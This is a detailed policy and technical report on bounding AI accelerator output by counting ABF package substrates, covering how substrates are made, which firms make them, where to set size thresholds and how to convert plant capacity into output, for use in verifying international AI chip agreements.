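# Estimating the limit that ABF package substrates set on AI accelerator output

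## How a count of package substrates limits the number of accelerators

A package substrate is a small, dense circuit board that sits between a computer chip and the much larger board of the machine around it. Every high-end AI accelerator, the kind of processor companies use to train and run AI models, is mounted on one. The substrates under accelerators are large and have many layers of wiring, and nearly all of them use Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), made by a Japanese food company, as the insulation between those layers. Few plants can make such substrates. An inspector who knows how many the plants made in a year can work out a limit on accelerator output without counting packaging machines, because nobody can have finished more accelerators than there were substrates to mount them on.

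An accelerator here means one finished package, however many processor chips it holds. Some vendors count the chips instead, so their sales figures for a design with two chips per package have to be halved before they can be compared with a substrate count.

### What an accelerator package contains

The processor chips, which do the arithmetic, lie at the top. Next to them are stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), placed close by so that data reaches the processor quickly. Processor and memory share a thin wiring layer called the interposer. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that this layer is needed because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two. Today's leading accelerators rely on Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), a process owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. As the name indicates, the chips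 go onto a wafer of interposers, which is then cut into pieces, and each piece goes onto a substrate.

In the last step, other companies mount the substrate on a server board. Packaged modules go to firms such as Dell and Supermicro, which, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), build them into servers and racks along with thousands of cheaper parts.

The substrate's main function is to spread connections out. The contacts on the underside of an interposer are a little over a tenth of a millimetre apart, while those on a server board are closer to a millimetre apart, and the substrate has to route every signal from one spacing to the other. According to heise online's *Chip carrier shortage*, the substrate of a modern desktop processor contains up to 2,000 copper traces for this purpose, and that of a server chip many times more. The substrate also carries power.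 A processor that draws 1,000 watts at about one volt needs roughly 1,000 amperes, which the substrate has to deliver evenly across the whole area.

An ordinary circuit board can't do this because its lines and drilled holes are several times too coarse to reach contacts so close together, and because it expands too much when heated. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million per degree Celsius, and ordinary board material by roughly 15. According to heise online, a graphics processor can go from room temperature to 100 °C in a short time. Across a package 50 millimetres wide, a rise of 75 degrees lengthens the silicon by about 0.011 millimetres and the board by about 0.056. The difference is about a third of the gap between neighbouring contacts, enough to bend the assembly and strain the solder joints each time the processor heats up and cools down.

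Substrate makers limit expansion through the core, the stiff middle layer of the substrate, made of resin reinforced with glass cloth. For large substrates they choose T-glass, a cloth that expands very little when heated. They make the fine wiring by building outwards from the core, one layer at a time. Machines press ABF onto both faces, burn tiny holes through the film with a laser, and plate copper into the holes and over the surface to form the next set of lines. This cycle, called a build-up pass, adds one layer to each side, so seven passes put fourteen layers around the core. Because every pass sends the piece through the same machines again, a substrate with more layers takes up more of a plant's capacity. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists the Japanese firms Ibiden and Shinko Electric as important suppliers.

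### The bound

One accelerator uses one large substrate. That gives the inequality on which everything else depends:

N ≤ (S + K) × a

N is the number of accelerators finished in a given period. S is the number of usable accelerator-class substrates that plants made in that period, K is the number that packaging companies drew from stock, and *a* is the share of substrates that end up in a working accelerator after assembly.

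S includes every substrate with enough area and layers to carry an accelerator, even those used for server processors or network switches. Counting them keeps the inequality true but raises the limit. A substrate is "usable" if it passed the maker's final test, so S already excludes the plant's rejects.

The opening stock of substrates, K, can make a one-year limit uncertain, because an outsider may have little idea how many substrates are in warehouses. It matters less over several years, because packagers can use up the opening stock only once. If the stock equals half a year of production and production stays level, it raises a one-year limit by 50 per cent and a five-year limit by 10 per cent.

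The factor a depends only on failures in final mounting and testing. In CoWoS the substrate is attached last, so a fault in joining the chips to the interposer wastes silicon but no substrate if the packager catches it before that step. Since a cannot exceed 1, an inspector who knows nothing about assembly losses can set it to 1 and still have a valid upper limit.

An invented example shows why the limit has to use the cautious end of each range. Suppose S lies between 8 and 10 million, K between 0.5 and 1.5 million, and a between 0.90 and 0.98. The midpoints give 9.4 million accelerators. That may be a sensible estimate, but it is no upper bound, because packagers could have finished 11.3 million if all three quantities were at the top of their ranges. An upper bound is a number that true output cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold, and only 11.3 million qualifies. (For a quantity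 that one divides by, such as the plant capacity that each substrate takes up, the cautious value is the low one.)

If the industry has nothing to hide, the 95th percentile of the combined distribution gives a lower and more realistic figure than setting all three quantities to their extremes, since they rarely all reach them at once. The percentile is less convincing when one party wants to deceive the inspector, because that party can choose where the errors fall and will make them all fall the same way.

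### When one bound is better than another

An analyst could also estimate a limit on accelerator output by counting other things, such as processor wafers, memory stacks or bonders (the machines that place and join chips inside a package). People who compare these limits tend to call one of them "tighter", which can mean three different things.

Slack is the upper bound divided by true output, so a slack of 10 means that the bound allows ten times what the industry really made. It can differ greatly between inputs. According to Epoch AI, four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 per cent of the world's capacity for leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and PCs take most of the rest. The same four took 80 to 85 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS supply, even after TSMC had expanded it through 2025. For these designers, a bound that assumed all leading-edge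 wafers went into their accelerators would therefore be around nine times too high, while one that assumed the same of CoWoS would be only about 1.2 times too high. Both numbers are somewhat lower for the industry as a whole, because other accelerator designers use part of the remainder. A bound based on substrates is also too high to some degree, since other large chips need them too.

The range of uncertainty is separate from the slack. It runs from the lowest to the highest defensible value of the limit itself, which in the invented example is 7.7 million to 11.3 million, a ratio of about 1.5. A limit can be very certain and still very loose. An exact count of the world's advanced wafers, for example, would have almost no uncertainty but would still have a slack of nine. The low value of 7.7 million also doesn't mean that manufacturers made at least that many accelerators, because some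 of the substrates may have been used for other chips or stored in a warehouse.

Limits also differ in their resistance to concealment, meaning how much a cheat would have to hide to make the limit false. A company's own sales ledger might yield a figure with almost no slack or uncertainty, but one false entry would make it wrong. To evade a substrate count, a state would need a secret substrate plant, or false records at a known plant that also match that plant's purchases of film and glass cloth.

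The more slack the upper bound has, the more undeclared accelerators an inspector could miss. If the parties to an agreement have declared D accelerators and the upper bound is B, there are at most B − D undeclared ones. With a bound of 11.3 million and 9 million declared, up to 2.3 million undeclared accelerators could exist without contradicting the count.

Two valid bounds are always at least as good as one, because the lower of the two still holds. The second makes the inspector harder to fool only if it is independent, meaning that an error or deceit that spoils one bound leaves the other intact. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one check and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another. If the checks are fully independent, the chance of getting past both is 0.2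 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. Without independence it can be as high as 5 per cent, in which case the weaker check adds nothing. Counts of substrates and bonders are not independent if the inspector takes both from the records of the same packaging plant, or uses the same mistaken number for assembly losses in both, even though different companies make the substrates and the bonders.

### Why an agreement on AI chips would need such a limit

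Several groups have drafted international agreements that would restrict AI development by controlling the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed. It would require states to keep any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators in declared, monitored facilities. Inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory until it was installed in such a facility, and the agreement's governing council could cap annual production. These measures depend on inspectors knowing where accelerators are made. A state that wanted more accelerators could report working processor chips as scrap, divert some memory, and package the two together in an undeclared plant.

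Accelerators are hard to find after they are made. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites and other methods can mostly detect a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to disguise it, but that detection gets much worse below that size. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer following chips from manufacture to searching for secret data centres. The *Summary* (2026) of that work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) repeats the advice and adds that many data centres train no AI.

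Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures as a backstop, with the same subtraction as above. Researchers at Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The weak point is the total, because the 20.2 million would probably not include chips from an undeclared packaging line. A substrate count provides an independent check on that total, since the undeclared line would also have needed substrates.

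### What the published proposals would monitor

Earlier papers have also proposed counting production. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, proposed inspecting semiconductor plants to establish how many chips they make, and using customs data on components and raw materials. The proposals of 2025 are more specific about where to look. Scher and colleagues list the fabrication of HBM and processor chips, then testing, packaging and assembly. In their notes, they suggest that monitoring could begin with these steps and with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, propose watching for the construction of new chip plants, inspecting existing ones (for instance, to enforce a limit on the number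 of chips they make), and controlling equipment and materials. Their example of a material is silicon wafers. Harack and colleagues call supply-chain verification important for many agreements and mention specialised equipment and materials, but refer readers elsewhere for the details.

Package substrates appear in none of these lists, nor in the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, who sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Six of the proposals include some tracking of chip production and two include production caps, but none of the eleven categories that deal with newly made chips concerns substrates. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six "largely independent" layers of verification, from security features inside the chip to whistleblowers and national intelligence. They explicitly aim to establish that no actor has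 hidden AI data centres or large scattered collections of AI chips. Counting parts would serve that goal, but it is not one of the six layers.

The most likely reason these authors left out substrates is that they looked for the narrowest points in the supply chain. One company dominates advanced packaging and three make HBM, whereas more firms make substrates, which also go into many other products. That is a fair reason to start elsewhere, but a weaker one for omitting substrates altogether, because a check on packaging is most useful when it does not depend on what the packaging companies report. The draft by Scher and colleagues could include such a check, since its article on production covers "key inputs to chip production" and leaves the exact list of monitored activities to an annex that negotiators have yet to write.

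## Which substrates to count and who makes them

An annex that listed package substrates as monitored goods would first have to define them. The plants that make ABF substrates for accelerators also make them for laptops, games consoles and network equipment, and most of those substrates could never carry a high-end accelerator. A workable definition has to exclude those, based on features an inspector can measure.

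A substrate is accelerator-class if it reaches both a minimum area and a minimum number of build-up layers, whatever chip it ends up carrying.

### How large the packages are

Nvidia doesn't publish the substrate sizes and layer counts that this estimate needs. On its developer forum, sarthak.srivastava14apr asked for both figures for a graphics processor in *Can some please tell me following specs for NVIDIA ADA Lovelace GPU*. The reply was that this information is proprietary, as it is for Hopper, the generation of accelerators that includes the H100. This hinders an inspector less than an outside analyst, because anyone who has an accelerator can measure its package with a ruler.

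An analyst without a package to measure can work out a substrate's minimum size from the chips, since it has to be at least as large as everything that lies side by side on it. Lithography machines can normally print chips no larger than 26 × 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, a maximum known as the reticle limit. An HBM stack takes up roughly 110 square millimetres. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, describe Nvidia's Rubin accelerator as two reticle-sized processor chips with eight stacks of HBM, the same basic structure as its predecessor Blackwell. Rubin's chips and stacks together cover 2 × 858 + 8 × 110, or about 2,600 square millimetres. The real substrate is larger because the chips need gaps between them and the lid needs a rim to rest on.

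| Package | Chips it carries | Substrate area (mm²) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop processor (Intel, LGA 1700 socket) | Processor only | 1,690 (45 × 37.5 mm) | Standard dimensions |
| Server processor (Intel, fourth-generation Xeon) | Processor chips, usually without HBM | 4,380 (77.5 × 56.5 mm) | Standard dimensions |
| Nvidia Vera server processor | One reticle-sized chip and several smaller ones | Above 860 | Estimate from the chips listed by Chu and colleagues |
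| Nvidia NVLink 6 switch | One chip | No useful estimate | One chip sets only a very low minimum |
| Nvidia Hopper | One 814 mm² chip, six HBM positions | Above 1,470 | Estimate from the chips |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Two reticle-sized chips, eight HBM stacks | Above roughly 2,600 | Estimate from the chips listed by Chu and colleagues |
| Nvidia Rubin | As Blackwell, plus separate input–output chips | Above roughly 2,600 | Estimate from the chips listed by Chu and colleagues |

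The minimum may be far below the true size. On a personal website, manishklach gives 80 × 80 millimetres (6,400 square millimetres) as the largest substrate for TSMC's CoWoS process, but names no source. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* notes that Rubin's heat spreader is about as large as Blackwell's. The two substrates may therefore be similar in size too, but the heat spreader hides too much to be sure.

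Layer counts are harder to establish because the layers aren't visible from outside. The same personal website, again without citing a source, lists 12 to 18 build-up layers for high-end substrates, which would mean six to nine build-up passes. That range gives a sense of scale but isn't reliable enough to justify excluding a substrate from a treaty count. An inspector would do better to cut open a few accelerators and count the layers.

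An inspector would also have to measure Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend, since a cutoff based only on Nvidia's products could miss them. There is some reason to expect similar results for the American designs. Koji Kawashima, who runs the substrate maker Ibiden, told Bloomberg in *Nvidia supplier Ibiden weighs faster expansion for AI demand* that other companies' AI chips would probably remain similar to Nvidia's in package design and materials.

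### Where to draw the line

The Xeon substrate in the table is well over the minimum size for a Blackwell accelerator, so no minimum area can include every accelerator and exclude every server processor. A minimum layer count is of limited help because large server processors also need many layers. Any threshold will count some substrates for other chips, and the remaining decision is how many to accept.

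Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack illustrates how a low line increases the slack. According to Chu and colleagues, the rack holds 72 Rubin packages, 36 Vera processors, 36 switch chips and 144 network adapter chips, two for each Rubin. If the line were low enough to include all of these, an inspector would count 288 substrates for 72 accelerators, a slack of 4. Raising it just enough to exclude the adapters would leave 144 substrates and a slack of 2. The slack would fall to 1 only if the line also excluded the Vera processors and the switches. A low line increases the slack even more for the industry as a whole, because millions of ordinary servers contain large processors but no accelerators.

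Setting the size line too high causes a different error, because the count can fall below the number of accelerators made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year manufacturers finish 8 million accelerators on large substrates and 2 million on smaller ones, while server processors use another 1 million large substrates and 6 million smaller ones. With the line above the smaller size, the inspector counts 9 million substrates and concludes that the industry made at most 9 million accelerators, when it made 10 million. With the line below the smaller size, the count is 17 million, which overstates output by a factor of 1.7 but is a true upper bound.

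So when in doubt, the line should be low. A reasonable starting point is 2,000 square millimetres, or roughly 45 by 45 millimetres. This is above the 1,690 of an ordinary desktop processor, which removes a very large number of pieces from the count, and well below the minimum for Blackwell and Rubin. Hopper is less certain. Its chips add up to less than 1,500, but its substrate also has to hold the gaps and the rim, so it is very probably over the line. An inspector should measure one before relying on that. The minimum layer count should also be based on measurement, and should be no higher than that of the simplest accelerator the agreement covers. Until it has been measured, the inspector can apply the area rule alone, which gives a looser but still valid bound.

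The right cutoff may also change over time. I-Connect007's *Inside the AI Hardware Boom* suggests that packages could reach 100 × 100 millimetres or more by 2027, five times the area of the proposed minimum. Raising the cutoff to match the newest products would be a mistake as long as anyone still makes the older ones. It would be better for plants to report their output in bands of size and layer count. The inspector can then calculate the bound for several cutoffs from the same records, and see how much of the total comes from substrates that only just qualify.

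### What an inspector can check on a finished piece

The definition uses area and layer count, which an inspector can measure without relying on what the plant's manager or its customer says. It ignores the chip a substrate ends up carrying because nobody at the substrate plant can verify it. Area takes a few seconds to measure. To count layers, the inspector cuts through one piece from a batch, polishes the edge and counts the copper layers under a microscope. This destroys the sample, but the inspector can quickly check that the remaining pieces are of the same type by measuring their thickness.

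A finished substrate gives some evidence of its intended use. Bloomberg reports that substrates have to be tailored to each chip, and that many customers consult Ibiden early in product development for this reason. The pattern of contacts is therefore specific to a chip design, and an inspector with the drawings could match the substrate to it. But the drawings come from the customer, and a chip designer who wanted to deceive the inspector could lay out an accelerator with the contacts of a declared server processor, or declare the substrate under a false product name. The chip is mounted only after the substrate has left the plant, often in another country.

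Knowing what a plant or production line is for also doesn't help much. Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) describes an agreement under which Samsung Electro-Mechanics will supply Nvidia with substrates for both AI processors and network switches from lines dedicated to Nvidia. Labelling those lines "accelerator" would overcount accelerator substrates, while labelling them "networking" would undercount them. A line's use can also change over time. In Mizuno's *Ibiden Shifting Gears to Meet AI Demand, Says President* (2025), Kawashima said that Ibiden had moved part of a plant that once made substrates for Intel over to products for AI servers.

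### Ibiden

Ibiden is the leading maker of substrates for AI accelerators. It learned the substrate business largely by working with Intel. Citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ibiden is believed to hold more than half of the market for the high-performance substrates used in AI servers, but this is not a measured figure.

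The plants are close together, in Gifu Prefecture in central Japan. In the June 2025 interview with Mizuno, Kawashima named three that were making package substrates: Ogaki (running at full capacity), Ogaki Central (which had made the Intel parts) and Aoyanagi. A fourth, at Ono, was to start mass production within the fiscal year and ship mainly to Nvidia, and Ibiden hoped to add a fifth at Gama. Faisal says Ono opened in October 2025, whereas EconoTimes' *Ibiden Approves ¥171.5 Billion for GPU Packaging-Substrate Production at Ono* (2026) gives early 2025. The October date fits better with Kawashima's statement in June that mass production had yet to start. An analyst who used the earlier date would count months of output that the plant probably never had.

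Besides Nvidia and Intel, Ibiden's customers include AMD, Samsung Electronics and TSMC. Bloomberg reported that Intel once provided 70 to 80 per cent of Ibiden's revenue from package substrates, but only about 30 per cent in the fiscal year that ended in March 2024. Even so, AI chips accounted for only a little more than 15 per cent of Ibiden's total sales of about ¥370 billion at the end of that year, or somewhat over ¥55 billion. The total also includes ceramics, such as exhaust filters for diesel engines. Total revenue is therefore a poor guide to how many accelerator-class substrates the company makes. *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029* (Chiang, 2026) reports new spending by the company on substrates for ordinary processors as well as for AI servers.

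The best evidence that Ibiden can make the largest class in volume is a December 2024 Bloomberg report that all of Nvidia's AI semiconductors used Ibiden's substrates. Hideki Yasuda, an analyst at Toyo Securities, said that Ibiden was the only company able to mass-produce them at a good yield, and that Taiwanese competitors would not take much of its share.

The first of these statements could mean either that every accelerator Nvidia sold had an Ibiden substrate, or that every model used Ibiden substrates for at least part of its production run. Ibiden's output alone would have limited Nvidia's in 2024 only on the first reading. Bloomberg's wording favours that reading, but the same article describes Ibiden as the "dominant" supplier, which leaves room for others. Yasuda's statement is also narrower than it looks, because "a good yield" is a commercial standard. A plant that has to throw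 away half its substrates will lose Nvidia's business, but the other half still work, and a government that wanted accelerators badly enough might accept the waste.

Good yield is difficult mainly because of size. Kawashima explained to Mizuno that larger substrates warp slightly, and even this can cause bad electrical connections when the packager attaches the chips. Evertiq also mentions the very fine wiring that keeps signal losses down and the capacitors that makers increasingly embed in the substrate to keep the power supply steady. Packagers help keep the substrate flat. Chu and colleagues note that Nvidia added a stiffener to Rubin in addition to the lid, while Blackwell had no stiffener.

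### Unimicron

Yasuda was too confident about the competition. In December 2024, Bloomberg described Unimicron, a Taiwanese company, as one of several rivals interested in the market. Fourteen months later, Brown (2026), in *Unimicron*, treated the company as Ibiden's equal in the most advanced substrates. According to 张, in *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍*, Nvidia reserved capacity in October 2026 at Unimicron's KF site in Taiwan, where Unimicron is expanding. A customer does not usually reserve production lines at a company whose substrates it can't use, so the reservation is good evidence that Unimicron has qualified for at least some of Nvidia's products, but weak evidence of how many pieces the company ships.

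Unimicron started in Taoyuan in 1990 making ordinary circuit boards and moved into package substrates in the 2000s. According to Brown, it keeps production of advanced substrates in Taiwan, near TSMC, and is putting most of its circuit board expansion in Thailand. It also produces in China, Germany and Japan. Brown also says TSMC, Intel and AMD could not easily switch to an unproven substrate supplier, which suggests that they buy from established ones.

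Unimicron has converted two factories in Taiwan and one in China to make boards for accelerator modules. These are the larger boards on which finished packages sit in the next stage of assembly. News reports often group them with substrates as "AI boards", but an analyst who included them in a substrate count would count the same accelerator twice.

### Whether only two companies can do it

Brown goes further and says that only Ibiden and Unimicron can make ABF substrates to the specifications AI accelerators need. If that were true, an inspector's work would be much easier, with perhaps half a dozen sites in two countries to watch. But relying on the claim is risky, because if other companies can also make these substrates, S would omit their output and the upper bound could fail.

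Events in 2026 are evidence against it. Evertiq reported in October that Samsung Electro-Mechanics had become a supplier of substrates for Nvidia's AI processors and was due to start deliveries from its sites in Sejong and Busan before the end of the year. 张 adds that the company's existing Korean plants could provide extra capacity immediately. Brown says qualifying a new supplier takes years of testing, so Samsung Electro-Mechanics must have been well on the way to meeting the specifications when he wrote.

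The case of Kinsus, another Taiwanese maker, is older but less clear. NVIDIA (2026) announced in November that Kinsus would expand the advanced ABF capacity it dedicates to Nvidia at its Taoyuan campus to more than 3.5 times the current level. Kinsus therefore already had such capacity, and the announcement refers to an existing supplier relationship. In a separate post about its Taiwanese partners, NVIDIA lists Kinsus and Unimicron among the key wafer and chip partners for the Vera Rubin systems. NVIDIA does not say in either text which chips the Kinsus substrates carry. The substrates could be for Rubin accelerators, but a Vera Rubin rack also contains server processors, switches and network adapters, and a company could supply substrates for any of those without being able to make the largest class.

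Customers other than Nvidia also matter. *AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* (Wang, 2026) reports that Taiwan's three leading substrate makers, Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB, were expanding again to supply buyers of graphics processors, ordinary processors and custom chips, the category that includes Google's and Amazon's accelerators. Nan Ya PCB has plants in northern Taiwan and in Kunshan, China. An August article, *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* (Wang, 2026), reports that Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies are all securing ABF substrate capacity through 2028. With so many buyers competing for supply, at least some custom accelerators probably use substrates from companies other than the two Brown names.

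His claim may have been nearly true for Nvidia's largest packages in early 2026. Samsung Electro-Mechanics describes the Nvidia deal as its entry into the high-end AI market, and there is no proof that Kinsus was making substrates for Nvidia's accelerators in volume by then. But the claim was probably already wrong about who can make accelerator-class substrates in general, and by the end of 2026 it is clearly out of date.

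Three more companies belong on an inspector's list, although there is less evidence that they make the largest class in volume. Shinko Electric, based in Nagano Prefecture, Japan, has long supplied substrates for Intel's processors. AT&S, an Austrian company, has substrate plants in Leoben, Chongqing and Kulim, Malaysia, and AMD is an important customer. LG Innotek, which makes its substrates in Gumi, South Korea, entered this part of the business only in 2022 and began with simpler products. All three have much of the necessary equipment, and any of them could qualify for larger packages, as Samsung Electro-Mechanics did. Makers based in China raise separate problems of access and evidence.

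Including all eight companies does not loosen the bound. The inspector counts only finished pieces that meet the definition, so a company that makes no accelerator-class substrates adds zero to the total. The inspector has to visit more plants, but leaving out a company that does make these substrates would be much worse, since the bound could then be false.

Counting only at Ibiden would take less work, but it requires knowing Ibiden's share of the pieces made. If that share is more than half, the world total is less than twice Ibiden's output. Published market shares, however, usually refer to revenue. Suppose Ibiden has 55 per cent of the revenue and charges 1.5 times as much per piece as its competitors because it makes the largest substrates. Its share of the pieces is then only about 45 per cent, and the world total is 2.2 times its output. Doubling Ibiden's count would set the limit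 about 10 per cent too low.

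## How much plant capacity one accelerator substrate takes

An inspector who lacks a trustworthy count of finished substrates can estimate output from a plant's capacity, the number of panels its machines can process in a year. The inspector can also use this calculation to check a plant's own figures, because declared output needs an explanation if it is far below what the number of panels processed would imply. The number of substrates a given capacity can produce depends heavily on the product. In the example below, one accelerator substrate takes about 18 times as much capacity as one for a desktop PC.

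### The manufacturing steps

Plants make substrates many at a time on panels about half a metre across and cut them apart near the end. The core starts as a sheet with copper foil on both faces. Mechanical drills make holes through it. The plant plates the walls of the holes with copper to connect the two faces, fills the holes with resin, and etches the foil into a wiring pattern.

The number of build-up passes is the published layer count minus the layers in the core, divided by two. The core can contain more than two layers of copper. The Polymer Innovation Blog describes a 3+4+3 substrate, which has four copper layers in the core and three on each side of it, so its ten layers take only three passes.

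Each pass begins with applying the film. According to Altium's *Newer PCB Materials*, the plant cleans the surface, dries the core at 130 °C for half an hour, cuts the film to size and lays it in place. A machine then presses the film on under vacuum and heat, and an oven cures it for half an hour at 170 to 190 °C. KLA, which makes inspection equipment, says that the vacuum removes air bubbles and that the film must be even, partly because the laser settings in the next step depend on the thickness.

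Carbon dioxide or ultraviolet lasers then burn holes through the film to the copper below, as the Polymer Innovation Blog describes. Chemical baths remove the residue and roughen the surface so copper will stick. The plant deposits a very thin copper layer everywhere, covers it with a light-sensitive coating, and uses light to open channels in the coating where the wires will go. Electroplating fills the channels and holes with copper. Finally, the plant strips off the coating and etches away the thin copper between the wires.

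Chip Scale Review (2023) describes a typical process in which ten of the steps repeat for every layer. Plants add layers to both faces of a panel in the same pass because the panel would bend if one side had more layers.

After the last pass, the plant coats both faces of the panel with solder mask, a protective layer with openings for the contacts, and cuts the panel into pieces. Test machines probe the contacts for broken connections and short circuits. Pieces that pass this test and are flat enough for the customer count as finished substrates.

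### Why large, many-layered pieces use so much capacity

A panel that needs ten passes uses the laminators, lasers and plating baths two and a half times as often as a panel that needs four. A panel also holds fewer substrates when they are large, so each one accounts for a larger share of the panel's processing.

Large pieces also fail more often, because more area and more layers leave more places for defects. A defect in any one layer can ruin the whole substrate, according to Onto Innovation, another equipment maker. For example, Chip Scale Review reports that a particle or bubble trapped under the film distorts the wiring above it, and that debris can remain in a hole after laser drilling. The plant can't remove a bad piece halfway through, because it is still part of the panel. A piece ruined in the second pass therefore goes through the other eight and takes up as much capacity as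 a good one.

Warping adds to the losses. The core and the silicon expand by different amounts, and the layers of film and copper pull on the core as they cool. For a given curvature, the height of the bow grows with the square of the width, so a piece 100 millimetres wide rises about seven times as far as one 37.5 millimetres wide. aaig's *Glass Core Substrate Sector Research* places the main difficulty in the core and describes the problem as severe above about 100 millimetres. Some of these failures appear at the substrate plant, where inspectors reject pieces that aren't flat enough. Others appear only when the packager attaches the chips, which is the loss that Ibiden's president described to Mizuno. Losses at the plant lower S and losses in assembly lower a, so an analyst should avoid subtracting the same loss twice.

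### The conversion formula

The unit of capacity here is the panel-pass, one panel going through one build-up pass. The number of good substrates a plant can make is

good substrates = (panel-passes ÷ passes per panel) × pieces per panel × yield

Dividing the plant's capacity by the passes each panel needs gives the number of panels the plant can finish. Multiplying that by the pieces per panel gives the number of substrates it starts, and multiplying again by the yield gives the number that pass the final test.

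A simple model of yield assumes that fatal defects fall at random, like raindrops on paving stones. Let D be the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre in one pass, A the area of the piece and p the number of passes. The piece then collects D × A × p fatal defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

yield = exp(−D × A × p)

Area and passes have the same effect in this model. Doubling either one squares the yield, so that 80 per cent becomes 64.

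Designers of processor packages use similar formulas to estimate costs. *Cost-Aware Exploration for Chiplet-Based Architecture with Advanced Packaging Technologies* (2022) models organic interposers, which manufacturers also produce on panels. Its formula includes a separate factor for the loss of whole panels, for instance through breakage or a faulty plating bath.

### A worked example

The panel size determines how many substrates fit on each panel. I-Connect007 reports that a specification from the industry association SEMI sets two standard sizes, 510 × 515 millimetres and 600 × 600. It covers the carrier panels used in a related packaging process, so it doesn't prove what substrate plants use. But Song (2026), in *'Insulating Film' Emerges as a New Bottleneck for AI Chips*, cites a calculation by Meritz Securities for substrates on a 515 × 515 panel, almost the same as the smaller standard.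 The example uses 510 × 515.

If the plant leaves a 10-millimetre margin at each edge and a 4-millimetre gap between pieces, the usable area is 490 × 495 millimetres. This area holds 132 square PC substrates 37.5 millimetres wide, in 11 columns and 12 rows. It holds only 25 accelerator substrates 80 millimetres wide, in 5 columns and 5 rows.

If the PC piece, with an area of 14.1 square centimetres, needs four passes and has a yield of 97 per cent, D is about 0.00054 fatal defects per square centimetre per pass, or roughly one for every 1,850 square centimetres. With ten passes and the same D, the 80-millimetre piece, with an area of 64 square centimetres, would have 0.35 fatal defects on average and a yield of 71 per cent.

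| Piece | Pieces per panel | Passes | Yield | Good pieces per panel-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC, 37.5 mm | 132 | 4 | 97% (assumed) | 32 |
| Accelerator, 80 mm | 25 | 10 | 71% | 1.8 |
| Larger accelerator, 100 mm | 16 | 12 | 52% | 0.7 |

An 80-millimetre substrate takes about 18 times as much plant capacity as the PC substrate, mostly because fewer fit on a panel (a factor of 5.3) and each needs more passes (a factor of 2.5). Lower yield contributes a factor of only about 1.4. A 100-millimetre substrate takes 46 times as much capacity as the PC substrate, with yield contributing a factor of almost 1.9.

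As a rough check, Counterpoint Research puts the ABF in an advanced AI chip's substrate at about ten times the amount for a PC chip. In the example, area times passes is 11.4 times as large for the 80-millimetre piece as for the PC piece. The ratio of plant capacity is higher than the ratio of film because it also includes wasted panel edges and failed pieces.

The sizes and pass counts are realistic. *ABF 載板 2027-28 供不應求缺口擴大* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese brokerage KGI, gives the Blackwell substrate as 81.5 × 74.8 millimetres and the Rubin substrate as 100 × 91 millimetres with 18 to 20 layers. The plant needs eight or nine passes if the core holds two of Rubin's layers, and seven or eight if it holds four. Kyocera (2024) offers up to ten build-up layers per side on substrates about 120 millimetres wide. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' *High-Density Package Substrates for High-Integration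 Semiconductors* lists 26 layers at about 110 × 110 millimetres, which takes twelve passes with a two-layer core.

With KGI's dimensions and the same margins and gaps, a panel holds 30 Blackwell substrates or 20 Rubin substrates. At the example's defect rate, a panel-pass would produce 1.4 good Rubin substrates if they need nine passes, or 2.0 if they need seven. For an upper bound on output, the inspector should assume seven until someone has cut open a Rubin substrate to check.

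The older Hopper substrate measures 54.7 × 55.8 millimetres, and 64 fit on a panel. A plant that returned to Hopper-sized substrates could start more than three times as many per panel as it can for Rubin, probably with fewer passes. An inspector who knows only a plant's capacity therefore has to base the upper bound on the smallest and simplest accelerator substrate the plant could be making.

### How the layout changes the count

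Small changes in layout can change the limit substantially. If the plant in the example narrowed its gaps from 4 millimetres to 2, a sixth column and a sixth row of 80-millimetre pieces would just fit. The number per panel would rise from 25 to 36, which would raise the limit by 44 per cent without any new machines. Moving to a 600 × 600 panel would have the same effect on the 80-millimetre piece, and would raise the number of 100-millimetre pieces from 16 to 25.

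The Meritz figures also show the effect of layout. Song reports that a 515 × 515 millimetre panel yields 270 pieces of 830 square millimetres but only 20 pieces of 10,000. The larger pieces have 12 times the area, but the number per panel falls by a factor of 13.5 because large pieces leave more unused space at the edges. The example gives only 16 pieces of 10,000 square millimetres, probably because the pieces are a different shape. Pieces of 110 × 91 millimetres have almost the same area as the example's 100-millimetre squares, and 20 of them fit with the same margins and gaps.

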